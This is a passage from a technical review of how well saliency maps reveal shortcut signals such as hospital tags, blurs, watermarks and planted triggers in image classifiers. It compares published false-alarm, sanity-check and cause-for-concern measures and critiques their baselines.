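| Tag, "SISM-GT" | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, "SISM-GT" | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The two sets of numbers roughly agree for the tag but disagree completely for the blur, where Guided Backpropagation is the worst method in one set and the best in the other. If the higher numbers were right, the maps would match the mask about as well for the blur as for the tag, and the contrast between visible and non-visible signals would disappear in this task.

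The version Adebayo and colleagues published at ICLR 2022 has the same K-SSD scores for the tag and the same statement that all methods struggle with the blur. Its main text puts the blur scores in an appendix, so it doesn't settle which set is correct. The second set may come from an earlier round of experiments or a different mask, but neither version explains where it came from.

The lower scores are more likely to be the intended result, because they are labeled with the measure the paper defines and they agree with its conclusions. Still, these scores alone are not enough to establish the contrast between tag and blur.

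### Shares of attribution in the bird experiments

Zhou and colleagues provide a separate check that does not use SSIM. They measured what share of a map's total attribution falls inside the region $F$ that the signal can change:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. Darkening the whole map doesn't change this measure, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. The tester has to compare the share with the region's area, because a random map will put about 40 percent of its attribution in a region that covers 40 percent of the image.

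The networks in this test had learned from randomly reassigned labels, so they could reach their accuracy of more than 95 percent only by using the region. A correct map should therefore put nearly all its attribution inside it. Zhou and colleagues tried the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None consistently put close to 100 percent of the attribution there. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent for regions that covered 40 percent of the image, which is about halfway between a random map and a correct one.

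This result is worse than the tag scores suggest and harder to explain away. The best method put 31 percent of its attribution outside the region, although Zhou and colleagues allow for an influence of at most 5 percent there.

SHAP's performance also depended heavily on the kind of signal. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied more on the signal, so the signal's share of the attribution should have risen. It did for SHAP with the watermark, but the trend was slight or erratic for the other combinations of method and signal.

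Maps often did better on images with a watermark than on images where its absence was the clue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for a watermark and outputs "negative" by default when it finds none. LIME greys out parts of the picture and measures how the output changes, so it can test the effect of removing a watermark but not of adding one. A map of a negative image may therefore mislead a viewer about the reason for the output, even when the tester knows exactly which signal the network uses.

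Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of visibility by training groups of five networks. Within each group, the signal's type and region stayed the same but its strength varied. For example, the watermark's font ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the blur's standard deviation from 2 to 10 pixels. If the network uses the signal, a good method should find it at every strength.

SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution. No other combination of method and signal showed a consistent rise in attribution as the signal became easier for a person to see. In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues describe this work as finding that attribution methods are ineffective for non-visible signals. That is accurate but incomplete, because most of the methods were also unreliable for the more visible signals. The experiment supports a contrast between visible and non-visible signals only for SHAP on watermarks.

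Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks while varying $r$, the probability of keeping each original label, from 0.5 to 1. All the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. Under the Shapley value, the signal's share is at least $1.5 - r$, a minimum that falls as $r$ rises. The share SHAP gave the watermark fell clearly as $r$ rose, and the gradient map followed the permitted range on images that carried the mark. They did not see this pattern for the other signals, even with SHAP, which is meant to estimate Shapley values.

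### Maps that change as the network learns a trigger

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a map changes as the network changes. They were dissatisfied with tests that delete the highest-ranked features and measure the drop in the class score. In one example from a network that detects vulnerable computer code, deleting the top fifth of the words chosen by either of two methods lowered the score by about 72 percent, while deleting a random fifth lowered it by 88 percent.

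Deletion may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an automatic detector flagged 64 percent of the altered images as unfamiliar, compared with 10 percent of the originals. Planting a signal avoids much of this problem, because the network sees the signal during training.

Their signal was a backdoor trigger, a small white square in the lower right corner that makes the network answer with a class chosen by the experimenters. They added it to 5 percent of the training data. Two of their tests use it:

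- **Evolving model.** The experimenters save copies of the network while it is learning the trigger. For each copy they record the probability of the chosen class and the share of the trigger's pixels that lie among the top 10 percent of the map.
- **Partial trigger.** They take the finished network and show it images with 10 percent of the trigger, then 20 percent and so on up to the whole square, recording the same two quantities.

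In both tests the score is the Pearson correlation between the two series, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in proportion. A third test uses no planted signal and compares changes in the map with changes in the training loss.

Integrated Gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests on CIFAR-10. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages over noisy copies and squares the values, scored 0.71. So did Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the picture and measures the effect on the class probability. LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes. He and colleagues' results are more favourable to some attribution methods than those from the bird experiments, but their tests are also less demanding. If a map's coverage of the trigger rose from 2 to 6 percent exactly in step with the class probability, the correlation would be 1 even though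 the map missed at least 94 percent of the trigger.

The two trigger tests can also give conflicting results for the same method. In the examples He and colleagues use to illustrate the tests, the plain gradient map scored 0.98 on the evolving model and −0.88 on the partial trigger. They recommend triggers that a network learns easily and that keep the same position, size and pattern, so the results provide little evidence about subtle signals such as a blur.

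They then reused the 2020 background design to see whether their tests would pick a good method for debugging. They pasted aeroplanes onto coasts and cats into bedrooms, trained a ResNet-18 network on these pictures, and tested it on other combinations:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aeroplane on coast, cat in bedroom | 96.65% |
| Cat on coast, aeroplane in bedroom | 64.55% |
| Aeroplane or cat alone | 58.45% |
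| Coast or bedroom alone | 90.10% |

The second row is the test with conflicting cues that the 2020 study lacked. He and colleagues list each pair of image sets in the order of the labels, with the coast first, so the 64.55 percent seems to be the share of pictures that the network classified by background. If so, it classified the other 35 percent by object, which means the background mattered more but the object still had considerable influence.

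He and colleagues nevertheless used a mask that covers only the background. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared had an SSIM of 0.81 with this mask, and Integrated Gradients had 0.25. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared had also done better on their trend tests for this network, so they concluded that those tests help people choose a method for debugging.

The comparison covers only two methods, and the mask may be unfair to one of them, Integrated Gradients. In the example shown, Integrated Gradients marked both the sky and the aeroplane, which could be accurate if the network uses both. The researchers acknowledge that the network may use the object, but argue that the top 10 percent of pixels should still be mostly background.

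The result also conflicts with the original 2020 experiment, in which Integrated Gradients had the highest score of all 15 methods on the strict mask and squared SmoothGrad had the lowest. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different networks and images, and Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared is not the same method as squared SmoothGrad. But a developer who chose a method by its SSIM with a background mask would have made opposite choices depending on which study they relied on.

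### Confirming a signal that the tester suspects

Adebayo and colleagues concluded in 2022 that maps can help a tester confirm that a model relies on a visible signal the tester already suspects. They add that the image must contain the signal, and that the tester must compute the map for the class the signal is aligned with.

Suppose a hospital suspects that its bone-age model uses the "MGH" tag to recognise pre-puberty hands. The tester needs a tagged X-ray, because a map of an untagged one has no tag to highlight. The choice of which class the map explains also matters, because the network computes a separate score for each stage of development. The tag might strongly raise the pre-puberty score but barely affect the late-puberty score. Software often explains the predicted class by default, so if the network predicted late puberty for this X-ray, the map could miss the tag even though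 the network had learned to use it.

A tester who meets both conditions and sees a bright patch on the tag has some evidence for the suspicion. A dark patch is weaker evidence against it, because so much attribution went to the wrong place in the bird experiments. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first do a dry run, training a model that is certain to use a known signal and checking that their chosen method highlights it. This would reveal a method that misses hospital tags altogether, but a method that finds one signal may still miss another, since results varied so much between types.

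Zhou and colleagues also point out that someone who knows which artifact to look for can compare the model's predictions on images with and without it. This is easy for a tag, which the tester can paste into some X-rays to measure directly how it affects the predictions. The comparison also works for a suspected blur, for which a heat map could at best point to the background. A map is more useful when the tester can't easily add or remove the suspected signal without changing the rest of the picture.

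## Maps that highlight a signal the model does not use

A highlighted hospital tag is evidence of a fault only if the saliency method usually does not highlight the tag for models that ignore it. Suppose a hospital has 100 bone-age models, 10 of which rely on the tag. The method highlights the tag for 9 of those 10, but also for 72 of the 90 models that ignore it. The chance that a model with a highlighted tag relies on it is then 9 in 81, or 11 percent, barely above the 10 percent a tester would assume without a map. If the method highlighted the tag for only 5 percent of the models that ignore it, the chance would be 67 percent.

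### Two scores for false alarms

In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues measured this problem by showing tagged pictures to normal models, which the spurious score had shown not to rely on the tag. They used two False Alarm Measures:

$$\text{FAM} = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\; E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{spu}})\big)$$

$$\text{FAM-GT} = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\; x_{\text{gt}}\big)$$

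FAM compares the normal model's map of a picture with the spurious model's map of the same picture. FAM-GT compares the normal model's map with the ground-truth mask. High values are bad on both measures. The table gives the results for the tag. Its "margin" rows give K-SSD minus FAM-GT, which is how much better the spurious model's map matched the mask than the normal model's map did.

| Task and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
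|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Bone age, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Bone age, margin | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knee arthritis, FAM | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Knee arthritis, FAM-GT | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Knee arthritis, margin | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds, FAM | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dog breeds, FAM-GT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
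| Dog breeds, margin | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

FAM-GT is above 0.4 for every method and task. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods seem to attribute importance to the tag even when the model doesn't rely on it, and they observed much the same for the stripes.

The gradient map for dog breeds has a negative margin. It matched the tag mask more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). The standard errors are about 0.01, so the difference is probably not due to chance. A tester who judged the two models by how closely their maps matched the mask would have picked the normal model as the faulty one.

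The normal model's map may have scored higher than the spurious model's without highlighting the tag, because the mask is almost entirely black and most of the SSIM score depends on how dark the map is outside the tag. For example, suppose that 5 percent of the SSIM windows touch the tag. The normal model's map leaves the tag dark, so it scores 0 in those windows, but it averages 0.80 in the rest, for a total of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The spurious model's map highlights the tag and scores 0.90 there, but it has more speckle elsewhere and averages 0.70, for a total of 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.71. The inputs are invented, but the totals match both published scores.

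The scores therefore show that similarity to the mask is a poor way to tell the two models apart, but not that a person looking directly at the tag would fail to do so. A better test would compare the tag's brightness with that of the rest of the same map, which Adebayo and colleagues don't report.

Guided Backpropagation had the highest K-SSD, FAM and FAM-GT in all three tasks. But its margin was also the largest of the four methods for knees and dogs, and almost the largest for hands. A tester who has a second map from a model known to be sound could therefore use Guided Backpropagation to separate the models about as well as with any other method here. A tester with only one map cannot make this comparison, and a map that resembles the mask could come from either model.

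For the blur, Adebayo and colleagues report FAM but not FAM-GT. The FAM values range from 0.33 to 0.73, each higher than the corresponding K-SSD. The spurious model's map of a blurred picture was therefore more similar to the normal model's map than to the mask it should have matched.

### Features that help a model without predicting the label

A map is not always wrong when it highlights something unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain why with an example that follows Haufe and colleagues' work of 2014. The label $z$ is either −1 or 1, and the model receives two features:

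$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is noise unrelated to the label. Suppose that it is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. Someone who guesses the label from the sign of $x_1$ is right in four of the six possible cases. Someone who sees only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. But a linear model with weights 1 and −1 is always right, because it subtracts the noise:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

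Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the label, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. A watermark printed across a photograph of a dog could be a suppressor. Even if watermarks appear equally often on dogs and cats, a network that detects one can correct for its effect on the pixels underneath.

The gradient of this model is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a map of absolute values gives both features the same importance. The map describes the model correctly, because changing either feature by one unit changes the output by one unit. But it misleads anyone who assumes that a highlighted feature must predict the label.

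The example is extreme because the noise cancels perfectly. Wilming and colleagues also work out a case in which the two features have Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With equal noise and a correlation of 0.5, the suppressor gets half as much weight as the informative feature. Its weight is zero only when the two noises are uncorrelated.

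Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By that standard, the gradient wrongly marks $x_2$ as important. Haufe and colleagues' method for linear models meets the standard by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the simple example, that covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

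This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease. A developer who wants to know what the model will respond to also needs the weights, because changing $x_2$ alone would change the model's output.

Suppressors also complicate tests that delete features and measure how much the model's error rises. Wilming and colleagues calculate that removing a suppressor, or shuffling its values among the examples, increases the error, so a map scores better on these tests if it highlights the suppressor. In simulations with linear data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LIME, SHAP, LRP and several other methods all assigned importance to suppressors. It cautions that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

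The term "false alarm" covers two different mistakes. A saliency method may highlight a feature that has no effect on the class score, in which case the map misrepresents the model. Or the method may correctly highlight a feature that the model uses, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model has learned a shortcut. If the developer then removes the feature, a sound model could become worse.

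FAM and FAM-GT are meant to detect when a saliency map misrepresents the model, but they do this imperfectly because a normal model's class score may still respond slightly to the tag.

### Watermarks that predict the class, mean nothing or are new

A study from February 2026 measured the brightness of the planted signal directly. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a translucent watermark, a light logo with some text, near the top of some of them. They made three versions of the dataset:

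- **Confounded.** The watermark appears on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it predicts the class.
- **Balanced.** The watermark appears on half of each, so it carries no information about the class but could act as a suppressor.
- **No watermark.** The networks never see it in training.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, from five random starting points on each of five data splits. To check whether the networks relied on the watermark, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The confounded networks scored 92 percent on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 79 percent when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The balanced networks scored 89 percent on both sets. The confounded networks had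 therefore learned to use the watermark to tell the classes apart.

The researchers then added the watermark to every test picture and compared five attribution methods. Deconvolution is a relative of Guided Backpropagation, Gradient SHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ divide relevance between units by different rules. The score was the relative importance of the watermark (RIW). If $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $s_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ the number of pixels in the picture, then:

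$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |s_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

A value of 1 means the watermark pixels are as bright on the map as the average pixel, and 2 means they are twice as bright. Since the watermark covers about 12 percent of the picture, a value of 2 means it receives about 24 percent of the total attribution.

Clark and colleagues also scored two "maps" that don't use the network at all. One came from a Laplace filter, which marks edges, and the other was simply the picture itself. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

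| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| The picture itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The values for dogs were slightly lower in every case. Without the watermark, the methods gave the same area between 0.97 and 1.24. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

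Every method highlighted the watermark in every setting, and the networks trained without it produced the brightest watermarks. Confounded networks gave it only slightly more importance than balanced ones. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in RIW, while the type of training data, confounded or balanced, explained 2 or 3 percent. The edge filter's score of 1.79 falls between the confounded and balanced scores for four of the five methods, and above both scores for Deconvolution. A developer who saw a watermark at 1.8 times the average brightness could tell almost nothing about whether the network used it to recognise dogs.

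Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much something stands out in the picture. The maps may instead be roughly right in all three settings, for different reasons. The confounded networks use the watermark as a clue, the balanced networks may use it to correct the pixels underneath, and it may disturb the networks that have never seen it. The AUROC of those last networks fell from 90 to 87 percent when half the test pictures had a watermark. If the maps are right in this sense, the methods are accurate about the models but still useless for finding shortcuts.

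The best evidence against this alternative comes from changing how the computer stores the pictures. Normally 0 stands for black and 1 for the brightest value. The researchers reversed this scale and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed almost exactly as before. The confounded networks' performance again fell from 92 to 78 percent when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

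With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, however, the effect reversed, and the watermark area received less importance than the same area without a watermark, even in the confounded networks. Integrated Gradients showed the same drop for confounded and balanced training, and no noticeable change for networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ continued to highlight the watermark.

Part of the reason may be that Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is all zeros, a bright pixel is far from it on the usual scale and close to it on the reversed one. A storage convention unrelated to what the network learned then partly determines whether a developer notices the watermark.

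A second experiment used brightness as the signal. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and measured how much importance each method gave to the lightness channel. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Every method except Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures than in darker ones, whatever the training data. Deconvolution responded to changes in lightness only in the networks for which lightness predicted the class, which is roughly what a developer would want.

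These findings come from small networks with three convolutional layers and saliency methods at their default settings. Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution before averaging. Signed maps might better separate networks that use the watermark as evidence for "dog" from networks that correct for it. The watermark should get mostly positive values for that class in the first kind of network, but might get a mixture of positive and negative values in the second.

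The networks used the animals as well as the planted watermark, which alone could identify only 80 percent of the pictures correctly. Even a perfect saliency method might therefore not show a large difference between confounded and balanced training.

Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the source tag on the horse pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues found with LRP. But in that case the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the tag, while the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider. If only prominence in the picture mattered, both maps should have highlighted the tag. This suggests that what a model has learned can sometimes affect its map more than prominence does, though it is only modest evidence because the two classifiers are very different.

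### Maps that barely change when the weights do

Clark and colleagues compared networks with different training. An older, simpler test compares a trained network with an untrained one. A network's reliance on a tag comes from training, so it exists only in the weights. If two networks have the same architecture but only one relies on the tag, they differ only in their weights. A method that ignores the weights will give both networks the same map, so the map can't show which one relies on the tag.

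*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper by Adebayo and other co-authors, turned this into a test. The researchers compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained network of the same design with random weights. They also included an edge detector for comparison, because it can produce a plausible map without a network. Some widely used methods produced maps that did not depend on the training data or the weights.

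In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test as an example of a software bug that resets part of a model. They took VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and randomized its weights one layer at a time, from the output layer to the first. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals.

Randomizing the higher layers barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one variant of LRP. All of these methods modify the backward pass through the network and combine contributions in a way that favours positive values.

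Adebayo and colleagues point to a proof by Sixt and colleagues (2019) that explains the result. Each layer on the way back multiplies the signal by a matrix, and the product of many matrices with positive entries approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. Two units and one small matrix are enough to show the effect:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

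Suppose the signal for one class starts as (1, 0) and the signal for another starts as (0, 1). After one multiplication they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), after two they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and after three they are (14, 13) and (13, 14). The two signals are now almost the same, and once software rescales them for display, a viewer could hardly tell which class each map is supposed to explain.

A saliency method that is insensitive to the higher layers can still be sensitive to the lower ones. Learning to rely on a tag may also change the lower layers, which would help explain how Guided Backpropagation could separate spurious models from normal ones by as much as 0.20 in the bone-age task. But the network combines features into a score for each class in the higher layers, so a method that ignores them may show that the network detects a tag without showing whether the tag raises the score for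 "pre-puberty", for another class or for none.

### Whether the randomisation test is fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures can make a good method fail a sanity check. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit. A correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a network with random weights may also respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to. The two networks' maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly.

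They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should use different parts of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99 percent accuracy. In the examples shown, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's map.

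In another task, Yona and Greenfeld placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps from the untrained network and from a network not yet adapted to the task covered both photographs. On this evidence, they saw no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

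Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. This is compatible with the VGG-16 result, because they compared networks that differed in every layer, while the VGG-16 maps stayed the same when only the higher layers changed. The proof by Sixt and colleagues also partly answers the objection, because it concerns how the methods compute a map and doesn't depend on which pictures the researchers chose. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test, that nobody should debug a model with a map that is independent of it, but they doubt that the test can do much to distinguish one method from another.

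Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. The test favours noise, because it rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the part of SSIM that compares patterns reduces to:

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

With the usual constant of 0.0009 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each map, this is 0.01, which is close to a perfect result. A method that drew random dots would pass easily. Plain gradient maps contain a lot of speckle, so their good results may partly reflect noise.

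Binder and colleagues also object that a partly random network may still behave much like the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change in the layers above can make the lake affect the class scores, so a correct map should leave it dark before and after those layers are randomised. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, the less active group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more after random weights replace the trained ones. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer may leave the class scores largely unchanged, in which case a correct map should also change little.

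They also found that the randomisation test disagreed with another way of judging maps. They covered the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation does poorly on the randomisation test, but on this measure it and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. This doesn't fully answer the doubts about Guided Backpropagation, since a map that traced the main object in every photograph might also do well when covering the object lowers the class probability.

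Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect a map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes when the maps keep their positive and negative signs, though it had failed with absolute values.

Researchers still use the test for new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, and took the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the model uses the regions its maps highlight. The test does not support that conclusion, because random noise would also have produced low similarity.

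Noise also affects the false-alarm scores. FAM is an SSIM between two maps, so a method with noisy maps can get a low, apparently good score whether or not it highlights the tag. Guided Backpropagation produces cleaner maps than the plain gradient, which may partly explain its higher FAM scores.

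## Whether the maps reveal a signal nobody has told the user about

In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains networks to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She receives a finished ResNet-50 model that a hospital plans to use. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag that appears on some of the X-rays. She can compute a saliency map for any image she has. Can she tell from the maps that the model is defective?

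A tester who suspects the tag can choose an X-ray that has one, compute the map for the class associated with the tag, and check the small area where the tag appears. The engineer doesn't know about the tag, so they don't know to take these steps. Adebayo and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagree about saliency maps. When the maps revealed a signal, someone had often known about or suspected it beforehand, and people seem to struggle when the signal is unexpected.

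They describe two ways the engineer could still find the tag. She might come across a tagged X-ray and notice that the map highlights the tag. Or she might inspect X-rays without tags and notice something wrong with their maps.

### Coming across a tagged X-ray

Suppose that a share $p$ of the X-rays she inspects carry the tag, and that the map of a tagged X-ray makes the tag stand out with probability $q$. If each X-ray is independent of the others, her chance of seeing at least one highlighted tag in $n$ maps is:

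$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

If 2 percent of the X-rays have a tag and their maps always highlight it, a user has a 64 percent chance of seeing it highlighted in at least one of 50 maps. If the maps highlight it only half the time, the chance falls to 39 percent. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) gives reasons to expect both rates to be low, since shortcuts can be rare and explanations may not reveal a shortcut in every picture, even when the model uses it consistently.

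The value of $p$ depends heavily on where she gets her images. In the knee experiments, the signal was on every training image of grade 2 arthritis, so anyone who looked through the training data would soon see it. X-rays from another hospital might have no tags.

She also needs a map for the right class, which she will probably get by default. Software usually produces a map for the predicted class, and a spurious model will usually predict grade 2 for a tagged X-ray.

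She then has to notice the highlight and recognise that it is a problem. Adebayo and colleagues say that judging whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A hospital tag takes little expertise to judge, but an engineer might not know whether a bright patch beside the joint is a symptom or an artifact. The K-SSD scores don't measure how well she would do, because they are based on comparing a map with a mask that she doesn't have. Adebayo and colleagues examined how well people do in a separate study with blinded participants.

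People have discovered such signals before. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, found the source tag on the horse photographs. But in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) complain that most analyses still examine one picture at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. The alternative is to search the maps of many pictures at once, as the clustering method SpRAy does, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

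### Looking for something odd in an untagged X-ray

If the X-ray has no tag, the map can't highlight one. The model's reliance on tags might still affect the map, but two small experiments gave conflicting results on whether it does.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 network that learned to recognise sheep from pictures with a planted patch. The researchers computed a Grad-CAM map for a test picture that had no patch and that the network had misclassified. The map mainly highlighted the sheep. The researchers say this is to be expected, because a method that analyses only the test picture can't show a patch that isn't there. An engineer who saw the map would probably conclude that the network had relied on the animal and made an ordinary mistake.

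Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, reports a visible trace. He trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles in tiny photographs, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile. The network scored 98 percent on pictures with the square and 63 percent without it. He then counted how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the corner where the square had been in training:

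| Model | Test pictures | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The corner covers about 2 percent of the picture, so 92 percent is far more than chance would produce. Highlighting an empty corner may be correct, since the missing square is evidence that the picture shows a cat. The signal can leave this trace only if its position is fixed, because otherwise there is no particular empty place to highlight.

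The result deserves little weight because it comes from lecture notes that an AI model largely wrote, and the notes give no figure for the normal model on pictures without the square. Birchfield also knew which corner to count, and he warns that visualisation exposes a shortcut "only if you know to check". Still, an engineer who saw the maps highlight the same empty corner in picture after picture might well ask why.

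### The Cause-for-Concern Measure

Adebayo and colleagues tested for such traces with their Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM), which compares a spurious and a normal model on a picture without the signal:

$$\text{CCM} = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{norm}}),\; E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{norm}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{norm}}$ is the picture without the signal, and the other symbols mean the same as in K-SSD. A high score means the defective model's map looks like a healthy model's, so the engineer is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

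| Signal and task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, bone age | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, knee arthritis | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Tag, dog breeds | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Blur, bone age | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, knee arthritis | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Blur, dog breeds | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

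Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps do not reveal the tag or the stripes to a user who doesn't know about them. Guided Backpropagation's similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag give this some support. The other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, which is weak similarity or barely above it on Adebayo and colleagues' scale. By that standard, these three methods produced clearly different maps for the spurious and normal models.

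The conclusion may still be right, because the engineer might not notice a problem even if the maps differ. But the scores alone don't establish it, because they lack a baseline. Two normal models with different random starting weights also produce somewhat different maps. If their gradient maps of the same knee had an average SSIM of 0.80, a score of 0.32 between a normal and a spurious model would be a striking change. If they also scored 0.32, the planted tag would have made no measurable difference.

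Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have compared normal models with one another, but they report no such comparison. Measuring this is feasible, since Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) studied how repeatable saliency maps were for pneumonia classifiers, both within one architecture and across several.

Adebayo and colleagues do offer a comparison with unrelated images. SSIM was below 0.00023 for two images of random noise and below 0.005 for natural images. These values are a poor baseline for saliency maps of a single X-ray, since both maps may trace the outline of the same bones even if the models have little else in common.

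Even with a good baseline, the engineer couldn't make the comparison herself, because she has only the defective model. She would have to recognise a map as abnormal without a normal one to compare it with. She would need to know what normal maps look like for this task, and the difference would have to be visible to people.

### Why one similarity score cannot settle the matter

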